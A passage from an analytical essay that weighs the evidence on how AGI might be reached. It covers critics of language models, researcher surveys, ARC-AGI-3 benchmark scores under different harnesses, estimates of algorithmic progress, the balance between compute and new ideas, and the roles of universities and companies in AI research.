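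These researchers cannot all be right about what should come first. Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a problem. A cognitive architecture of the kind Voss and Jovanović want is largely built-in understanding. Deutsch thinks that a stream of rewards and punishments imposed from outside would be "poison" to an AGI, while Sutton's systems learn from rewards. Their criticisms of language models overlap, but a funder who accepted them all would still have to choose between incompatible remedies.

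### How many researchers agree

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, published a report by 24 experienced researchers and a survey of the wider field. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) quotes the survey's finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

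According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, about 150 to 260 people did, and the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 of them. Those who answered may also have stronger views on the subject than those who skipped it.

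The question's phrase "current AI approaches" is broader than language models, but respondents had to decide for themselves whether it covered, say, a language model that writes and runs its own programs. The question also set no date, so the answer is compatible with the last two AI Impacts surveys, in which the median date for machines doing every task fell in the 2040s. Respondents may expect someone to find better methods by then.

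Other survey answers suggest what those methods might be. About 62% of respondents to the reasoning questions thought that at least half of a system that reasoned at human level would have to consist of symbolic, rule-based techniques. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel itself found current systems weak at long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning. Voss and Jovanović, LeCun and Sutton describe similar gaps, so their diagnosis was not fringe in early 2025.

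### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar. In the first two versions, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. When the second version appeared in March 2025, the best AI systems scored only a few per cent. By February 2026, Google was reporting 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think system.

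The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, then plan a way to reach the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation behind the tests tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and that people can solve all of them. A player's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline, so inefficient solutions lose marks. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

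OpenAI's Astra model has two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and the game. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discards the model's private reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model has chosen to write down. OpenAI studied this setup in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the oldest messages also dropped out once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at every turn.

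The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long records into summaries, much as OpenAI's own products do. On the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Software makers have reported larger effects. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports the developers' own result of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with their harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard.

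| Model | Harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% | Strands Agents |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% | ARC Prize |

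The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a very large gain. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But there's little reason to ignore the higher score when judging what the technology can do, because the extra software gave the model a better memory but no information about the games.

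ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might need far more exploration than people, even when they solved a game. The results count heavily against this. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game, which is a partial world model. Astra came out of the companies' existing research, so the results show that such systems can learn unfamiliar rules efficiently.

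The scores are weaker evidence about the physical world. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. LeCun is concerned with much messier surroundings, where the same action can have different results. Sutton could point out that Astra's notes help it within a single game but do not permanently change the network. A high score might also partly reflect skill gained through practice, which Chollet distinguishes from intelligence. ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for the main score, but 25 demonstration games are public, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar ones.

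### Mathematics and creativity

Mathematics offers a more direct test of whether AI can create knowledge. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and says the model has already helped solve long-standing open problems. A program can check answers to the FrontierMath problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them already knew the answers, so solving them shows great skill without adding to human knowledge.

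OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.6 Sol is more relevant. The company says the model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. It states that if no single link in a network is the only connection between two parts, some set of loops passes along every link exactly twice. A correct proof would be new knowledge that the model could not have copied. Specialists have to check the proof, or someone has to translate it into a formal language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI mentions the result only in passing and names no outside mathematician who has confirmed it.

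Even a confirmed proof would not answer all of Deutsch's argument, because people posed the conjecture and the rules of logic determine what counts as a proof. Scientific theories have no such quick check. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen* gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. His critics replied that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. They do, but nobody measured the shift until 1838. Developers cannot wait that long to reward a model for a good idea, so success in mathematics may not carry over to fundamental physics.

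Hassabis has proposed what he calls the Einstein test, which asks whether an AI system could discover relativity given only the evidence available to Einstein. In June 2026, Albergotti thought that the models available then probably couldn't. A developer could try the test by training a model only on texts from before 1905. It would be impressive if the model passed, but a failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from that period than companies now use for training.

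Deutsch doubts that any test of behaviour could show whether a program is an AGI, because an AGI has no fixed list of correct outputs and might refuse to take the test. He also thinks that early humans could already think creatively, but produced almost no innovations for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed innovation. An observer who judged them by their inventions would have missed their intelligence. A program may also fool a judge for longer and longer without coming any closer to being a person.

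The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* describes a case that Sam Altman put to Deutsch, in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. He cares more about the history behind the answer, including the choice of problem, than about the answer itself. But such evidence would arrive only once AGI existed. Until then, his theory gives forecasters nothing to measure, because he doesn't accept rising scores on any benchmark as a sign that AGI is getting closer.

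## Whether ideas or computing power is scarcer

If ideas are scarcer than computing power, a small team with enough money to work undisturbed could build AGI before the large companies, but if computing power is scarcer, even the best small team will lose to a rich one. Researchers can compare the two by asking how much computing power a better method saves. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power is as useful as having ten times the computing power. A laboratory with a hundredth of its rival's computing power therefore needs a method more than 100 times as efficient to get ahead, and it stays ahead only until the rival adopts the method too.

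### How researchers measure better methods

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a score and compare how much computing power models from different years needed to reach it. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early example, in which Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular image-recognition models and compared them with AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 convinced many researchers that such networks worked. By 2019, a model could match AlexNet with 44 times less computing power, an average drop of about 1.7-fold a year.

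Estimates of how much computing power newer methods save depend on the score researchers choose for the comparison. An old model can reach an easy score with a little more computing power, so newer methods appear to save little. It might never reach a hard score on any realistic budget, in which case newer methods appear to explain almost all of the improvement.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. Over the same period, developers' increases in computing power improved performance even more than better methods did.

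Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years and models must often be compared without having been tested on the same ones. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher drew a line for each of several levels of capability through the models that had reached it with the least computing power so far. The table gives both results, along with a best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which collects the published estimates.

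| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, after a later update of the data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly initial training | 6-fold (10 or 20 by other methods) | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted average) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
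| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out later training on problems with checkable answers, which has improved quickly. Scher measured how little computing power a developer needs to reach a level others have already reached. He warns that catching up in this way can be faster than progress at the frontier, where nobody has yet shown what is possible.

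The data are also thin, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. If that pace continued for a year, the computing power needed for the same performance would fall about 240 million-fold (5¹²). Scher's own trend lines range from a twofold fall a year at one level of capability to a 30,000-fold fall at another.

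A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that range showed the method was unreliable. He suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had inflated the result by using a great deal of computing power to make up for poor methods. Scher removed both, and the average fell only from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still argued that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, and that recent models need less computing power for training partly because they use more each time someone runs them. Even so, he forecast that the computing power needed to train a model to one recent score would fall about 13-fold in a year, which Scher thought quite likely.

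Estimates of algorithmic progress can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of three- or fourfold a year. One measures training, another uses the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei.

### The part played by data

Much of the algorithmic progress in these estimates may come from better training text. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection contained text from across the whole web that a program had picked as most likely to improve a model. At the largest size tested, better text made training 12 times as efficient,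 and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold gain, but using both together yielded only about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han also caution that their models were tiny. Large models may have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text, and many design changes helped mainly by keeping large training runs from breaking down.

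Data may be a third constraint, alongside ideas and computing power. A small laboratory can download public datasets for free. But the leading companies also spend billions of dollars on private data and training exercises, according to Epoch AI, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. If most of the improvement comes from this private material, a small team needs money for data as well as for chips.

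### Methods that need scale

A method might save the same proportion of computing power for everyone, or it might save more for those who already have a lot. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying to trace the savings between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. The 2024 estimate implies that the computing power needed fell about 22,000-fold over that period.

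Researchers trained a small transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the network then needed. The components included how the network keeps track of word order, how it rescales signals between layers, and the procedure that adjusts its values during training. Most of the newer components each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to the transformer from an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, the newer components improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

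Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million adjustable values. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly high level of error and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Its advantage grew with the computing power used. They extended the trend to the budgets of 2023 and estimated three contributions to the total gain:

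- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold. A developer using only 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, a very small training run, would have gained perhaps 20-fold from better methods over the decade. Hardware would have improved about 32-fold in the same time, so a small developer would have gained more from cheaper chips.

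The 352-fold figure is uncertain because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, according to Epoch AI, and the 2023 budgets were more than 100,000 times larger. Hardly anyone has worked out how to train very large LSTMs well, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total also falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, which better data or many small improvements could explain. The experiments stop at methods from 2023, before developers had much success with training on problems whose answers can be checked.

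In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues made a similar comparison by training language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, changing one method at a time. In the table, 1 means a method needed as much training as the standard model to reach the same error, and 2 would mean it needed half as much.

| Method | What it does | Smaller model | Larger model |
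|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Shares part of the network's working memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some of the others | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Moves data through the chip more efficiently | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps signals at a steady strength | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Records the distance between words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
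| The last three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the first two methods as dependent on computing power because they harmed the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one. They classify the other three as independent of it and conclude that AI would keep improving even if nobody could obtain more chips. But the combined gain from those three methods fell by almost half when the model merely doubled in size. If the gain kept shrinking as models grew, it would be worth little to a large company and would not help a small laboratory catch up.

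The experiment is too small to settle this. Every run stopped at 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps that full training would have taken. The figures for the first two methods are also questionable. In the larger model, both ended with a lower error than the standard model, so by the study's definition they should have scored at least 1.

For methods too expensive to test this way, Sanderson and colleagues used published results. They estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Most of the mixture-of-experts gain appears in very large models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate only a twofold gain from the same designs, so even the size of a well-known improvement is in dispute.

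### Whether finding the ideas took computing power

Researchers can discover a method with little computing power even if it is more valuable at a large scale. For example, the transformer's inventors trained the basic version with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. It translated English into German better than the best rival, which had needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. Anyone who read the results could see that the transformer was better, years before companies built enormous ones.

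Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI estimated how developers should divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. They recommended too little text, partly because their test models were small. The mistake did little harm at the sizes they had tested but more as models grew, and researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with larger experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory that can't afford larger tests will find it hard to tell which of its ideas are good.

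Some ideas don't work at all until a model is large enough. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes this point about reinforcement learning. A model that attempts 10,000 mathematics problems and solves one in 20 produces about 500 successes to learn from, while a model that solves one in a million will probably produce none. The method would have looked useless on GPT-2, even though the idea was sound.

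If AI systems take over AI research, ideas may become plentiful and computing power even scarcer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which the computing power available for training limits how much better algorithms can help. In that case, automated researchers could invent excellent methods in a few months and then wait years for the chips to use them. Epoch AI thinks this bottleneck makes a runaway acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out, since automated researchers might find methods that work well without more computing power or produce better training data.

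### The bitter lesson and the age of research

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* also explains why researchers tend to underrate computing power. Most plan as if the amount they have will stay the same, which is nearly true over a single project. With a fixed amount, the easiest way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. Over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the program built on expert knowledge.

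The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later outperformed those methods with even less built-in knowledge and more computation.

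Ideas still matter despite these cases. Search and learning are ideas too, and Sutton recommends looking for more methods that keep improving as computing power grows. The transformer is a good example of such a method.

His history is less encouraging for a small laboratory today. He attributed the growth in computing power mainly to falling prices, which help everyone. At the rate of hardware improvement that Gundlach and colleagues give, a laboratory with a constant budget gets about 5.7 times as much computing power after five years. But the computing power used to train notable models has been growing 4.1-fold a year, or about 1,200-fold over five years. At these rates, a laboratory that waited five years would fall about 200 times further behind.

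Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded the independent laboratory Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks ideas have become the scarcer input again. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because they knew a larger model would be better, which made it a low-risk investment. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

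Sutskever's main evidence is how little hardware past breakthroughs needed. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he estimates is equivalent to about two of today's chips. In the 1990s, researchers with good ideas often could not demonstrate them on the computers they had. He thinks computers are now powerful enough for a laboratory to prove an idea without the largest budget, though he accepts that more computing power helps build the best system.

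Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which one was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that its rivals had less left for research than their budgets suggested because they used much of their computing power to serve customers and many of their staff worked on products. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said OpenAI spread its experiments over many projects. This is plausible, but a company that spends more on experiments in a year than SSI has raised in total could afford to copy SSI's approach once it knew what that approach was.

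Sutskever thinks the missing ability is generalisation. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, while a model needs vast practice and can still fail at something simple. He says he has ideas about the cause but can't discuss them freely, so outsiders cannot judge them. He also has an obvious interest in persuading investors that a laboratory like his can win. The Decoder (2025) reports that he clarified after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

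OpenAI's Astra has since done well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but only after an enormous amount of training, so the result is consistent with Sutskever's complaint that models need far more practice than people.

### How far less money can go

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer doing well with less computing power. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed no better, took 30.8 million on superior chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, those runs would have cost about $5.6 million and $62 million. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because Llama was not especially efficient and V3's figure excludes the experiments DeepSeek ran beforehand. According to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the ban on shipping advanced chips to China is the company's problem, and that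 money never has been.

The release dates of reasoning models give a rough measure of how far open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leaders. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open model of similar ability, four months later.

The estimates of algorithmic progress show what lag to expect. If the computing power needed for a given level falls threefold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power matches the leader's present model after:

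log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

A tenfold gain in efficiency takes ten months if efficiency improves 16-fold a year, and about seven months if it improves 57-fold. DeepSeek lagged by only four months, so it probably had some help from following other labs.

Laboratories that follow a leader know that the goal is achievable, and they can often read about the leader's methods. They can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and needed only 3% of the computing power to train. The 3% excludes the computing power used to train the larger model. Distillation may explain only part of DeepSeek's success. No laboratory can use it to reach a level that nobody has reached before. A short lag therefore shows that a poorer laboratory can have AGI soon after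 a richer one, but it is much weaker evidence that the poorer laboratory could get there first.

### What would settle the question

The best evidence that ideas are scarcer than computing power would be a method that a small laboratory discovers, demonstrates with little computing power and uses to beat the largest models. The transformer did this for translation in 2017. A modern equivalent would need to work on many kinds of task. The laboratory would need to train its model without using output from larger ones, and test several sizes to see whether the advantage grew or shrank. If it won with 1% of the leaders' computing power, its method would be more than 100 times as efficient as theirs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the amounts of computing power used in 2017, so the new method would be a bigger advance than the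 transformer was at the time.

A large company could test today whether computing power is the main constraint on AI research. It could give two similar research teams the same problem, cut one team's computing power by 90%, and compare their progress after a year. If the team with less computing power found nearly as many improvements, and these still worked in the company's largest models, computing power would not be the main constraint. If that team fell far behind, or its improvements failed in the largest models, a small laboratory with good ideas would probably need a partner with more computing power to find out which ones worked.

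## Whether universities and companies steer research away from AGI

Voss, Jovanović and Marcus think that academics neglect AGI because they have to publish papers, and that companies neglect it because they have to sell products. The history of AI research contradicts much of this. Universities and companies developed almost all the methods behind today's most general systems, though few of the inventors were trying to build AGI. The critics have a better case against companies now, which are concentrating on fewer methods and publishing less about them.

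### Where the main advances came from

The table traces eight advances behind current language models and image generators to the teams that made them work well.

| Advance | What it does | Where and when | Authors | Main funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Works out how much each adjustable value in a network contributed to an error | UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon, 1986 | 3 | US Navy and a private foundation |
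| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | Lets a network retain information over long sequences | Technical University of Munich and a Swiss institute, 1997 | 2 | German public research agency |
| AlexNet | Recognises objects in photographs | University of Toronto, 2012 | 3 | Canadian public research funds |
| Attention | Lets a network pick out the relevant words in a sentence | University of Montreal, 2014 | 3 | Canadian public research funds |
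| Transformer | Uses attention alone, so it trains quickly on many chips | Google, 2017 | 8 | Google |
| Learning from human feedback | Trains a system on people's choices between its outputs | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | 6 | Donors and Google |
| Diffusion models | Produce an image by gradually removing noise | UC Berkeley, 2020 | 3 | US Navy and National Science Foundation |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | Rewards a model for reaching correct answers | OpenAI, 2024 | Large team | Investors |

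Universities made five of the eight, mostly with public money and teams of two or three. Since 2017 most have come from companies or from OpenAI, which was still a donor-funded non-profit when it worked on human feedback. Even Berkeley's diffusion team used chips borrowed from Google. Teams have also grown. DeepSeek's R1 paper, which explained how to train a reasoning model, lists well over 100 authors.

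Most of the inventors had narrow goals. Google's team was working on translation when it designed the transformer, and AlexNet's creators wanted to win an image-recognition contest. Neither project was a step in a detailed plan for AGI, so Voss and Jovanović would not have counted either as AGI work. But both produced methods that were useful far beyond the original problem, so working on a narrow problem diverts researchers from AGI only if the solution is also narrow.

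Universities also supported neural network research during much of the 1990s and 2000s, when it was out of fashion. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-authored both the backpropagation and AlexNet papers, worked on neural networks throughout the 26 years between them. A company that needed products would probably have given up on the research earlier. But fashion discouraged other researchers from joining him, and the critics could fairly say that the field would have advanced sooner if academics had cared less about fashion. Nobody knows how much sooner, because AlexNet also needed cheap, fast graphics chips and more than a million labelled photographs, which researchers in the 1990s did not have.

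The count depends heavily on which advances are listed. AlexNet used a design called the convolutional network, which Yann LeCun developed at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. If the convolutional network replaced attention on the list, and OpenAI's first GPT model of 2018 replaced diffusion, universities would get credit for only three of the eight advances. Crediting whoever published an idea first would instead raise the universities' count. A Finnish student described the core of backpropagation in his 1970 thesis, and researchers at Stanford published the idea of diffusion models in 2015.

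A bigger problem is that every item on the list contributed to a system that exists. Any such list would omit a method that AGI might need but that nobody has developed because nobody would pay for the work. The history is good evidence that universities and companies can support important research, but it does not rule out that they have neglected something equally important.

### Why universities no longer build the leading models

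No university laboratory can afford to train a leading language model, though a doctoral student could afford the two graphics chips used to train AlexNet. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) studied 650 notable models and classed the quarter that used the most computing power as large-scale. Academic laboratories' share of these large-scale models had fallen dramatically, and by 2022 teams made up entirely of company researchers were building about 81% of them. The paper names academics' limited funding as a key reason, since chips cost so much to buy or rent. It suggests that the gap may be smaller in China, where government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence provide money and computing power.

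The gap has since widened. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities produced one, and companies and universities produced five together. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42.

AI researchers have also moved into industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI faculty from universities as in 2006. Higher pay explains part of this, but researchers who want to study the largest models also have few places to do so outside industry.

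The figure of one model in 95 exaggerates the universities' decline. Epoch AI chooses the notable models by hand, for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or frequent citation, and a new idea tested only on a small model may not qualify. Universities still produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% from companies. Companies use some of this work in their systems. One example is FlashAttention, which researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo developed in 2022 to move data through chips faster.

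Stanford HAI counted 19 company papers among the 100 most cited of 2022, but six among those of 2024. Universities may have caught up, or companies may have stopped publishing their best work. The second explanation fits better with the companies' growing share of notable models. The 2024 count could also change, because newer papers have had less time to collect citations.

Voss and Jovanović are therefore probably wrong about what holds universities back now. Academics still need publications, as they did when they developed backpropagation and attention, but they can no longer test ideas on the best systems. Changing how universities judge their staff would do little to fix that. It would help mainly if AGI depends on a discovery that someone can make on a small machine.

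### Fewer topics and fewer published methods

The critics are on firmer ground when they say that AI researchers have crowded into the same few topics. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of subjects in a large collection of AI papers that researchers had posted online. One simple way to measure variety is to pick two papers at random and ask how likely they are to be about different topics. If ten topics each have a tenth of the papers, the chance is 90%. If one topic has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, it falls to:

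1 − (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²) ≈ 17%

Klinger and colleagues measured the variety of research in several ways, and their results were broadly consistent with a narrowing. Variety grew when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) first spread, then stagnated and perhaps began to decline. Companies concentrated on fewer techniques than academics did, mostly ones useful to the digital economy, such as language processing and computer vision. Elite American universities that worked closely with companies also had narrow research interests, which suggests that smaller institutions may be doing much to keep other approaches alive.

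It is sometimes reasonable for research to narrow. Once engineers had found a good design for aeroplanes, it made sense for most of them to improve it instead of continuing to test machines with flapping wings. Whether the same applies to AI depends on whether language models can lead to AGI, which we can't learn by counting research topics. If there is a reasonable chance that they can't, crowding has a drawback, because the thousandth team to improve the same kind of model probably adds less than the tenth team to try a different one.

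Companies have also become more secretive. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them, and made the code open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. According to Fudan University, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

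Publication has mattered in the past. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. If Google had kept the design secret, OpenAI would have had to find something similar or keep using older networks.

The delay from secrecy may still be fairly short. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek matched it within four months and published its own method. Suppose AGI needs six more advances of this size, each building on the last and made by a different company. If each company needs four months to work out what the previous one did, secrecy adds five waits, or 20 months. It adds less if one company makes several advances in a row, or if staff who change jobs take the ideas with them. It could add more if a company hides an idea that its rivals do not know to look for.

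Companies can hide failed experiments more easily than successful ones. A company whose new method works will eventually sell a product that uses it, so rivals know that something worked. They learn nothing about the methods it tried and abandoned, so several companies may each spend a year on the same dead end.

### Chollet's claim that OpenAI delayed AGI

François Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", because it had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing and because excitement over its language models had drawn people and money away from everything else. Chollet regarded these models as an off-ramp from the path to AGI. The software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, who was launching a new prize with him, added that open publication had led to the transformer, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper contained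 no technical detail.

At the time, Chollet worked at Google, OpenAI's rival, and was promoting a contest based on his own ARC puzzles. That does not make him wrong, but he gave no calculation for his estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay, and it is hard to justify. He said that laboratories had still been sharing everything four years earlier, so even if all progress towards AGI had stopped since then, the field would have lost only four years. His estimate therefore has to include damage that had not happened yet. For example, if OpenAI's influence halved the pace of progress from 2020 onwards, the delay would reach five years in 2030 and ten in 2040.

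He also blamed OpenAI for a narrowing of research that it may have accelerated but did not start. Klinger and colleagues published their findings in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. By then, deep learning had already attracted much of the field, and Google and Facebook were investing heavily in it.

Chollet said that in 2015 or 2016 there were a thousand times fewer people in AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. The number of publications has grown much less than that. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, a 2.5-fold increase. A field that grows 2.5-fold can reduce the share of its papers on alternative methods from 80% to 32% without publishing fewer of them:

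0.80 ÷ 2.5 = 0.32

Chollet's claim that "everyone is just doing LLMs", or large language models, is also not literally true. About 34,000 of the 2024 publications, roughly 13%, were on generative AI, while 21,000 dealt with knowledge-based systems, which reason from stored facts and rules, and 11,500 with logic and reasoning. These groups overlap, and some of the papers on reasoning are surely about language models. Paper counts also give a small theoretical study the same weight as a project that used thousands of chips. His claim is closer to the truth about where money and computing power go than about what researchers work on.

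His own puzzles soon provided a better test. The best result he and his hosts discussed in June 2024 was about 35%, from a small language model that Jack Cole had trained further on each puzzle before it answered. The new contest offered $500,000 for a score of 85%, and Knoop expected that to take years. OpenAI's o3 model passed that target within six months, scoring 87.5% on the same kind of puzzle in December 2024. It could not win the prize because it used far more computing power than the rules allowed.

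Chollet was partly right, because progress did need a new idea. o3 was more than a larger version of GPT-4, since OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. But the idea came from the company he accused of holding the field back, and it improved the language models he considered an off-ramp. OpenAI's success has also brought in money that other researchers can use. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and most of those chips could run a different kind of neural network.

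Chollet's estimate looks far too high. OpenAI could still have slowed AGI a little by encouraging secrecy, or brought it forward by attracting investment, and the evidence is not good enough to say which effect was larger.

### What longer funding did for biologists

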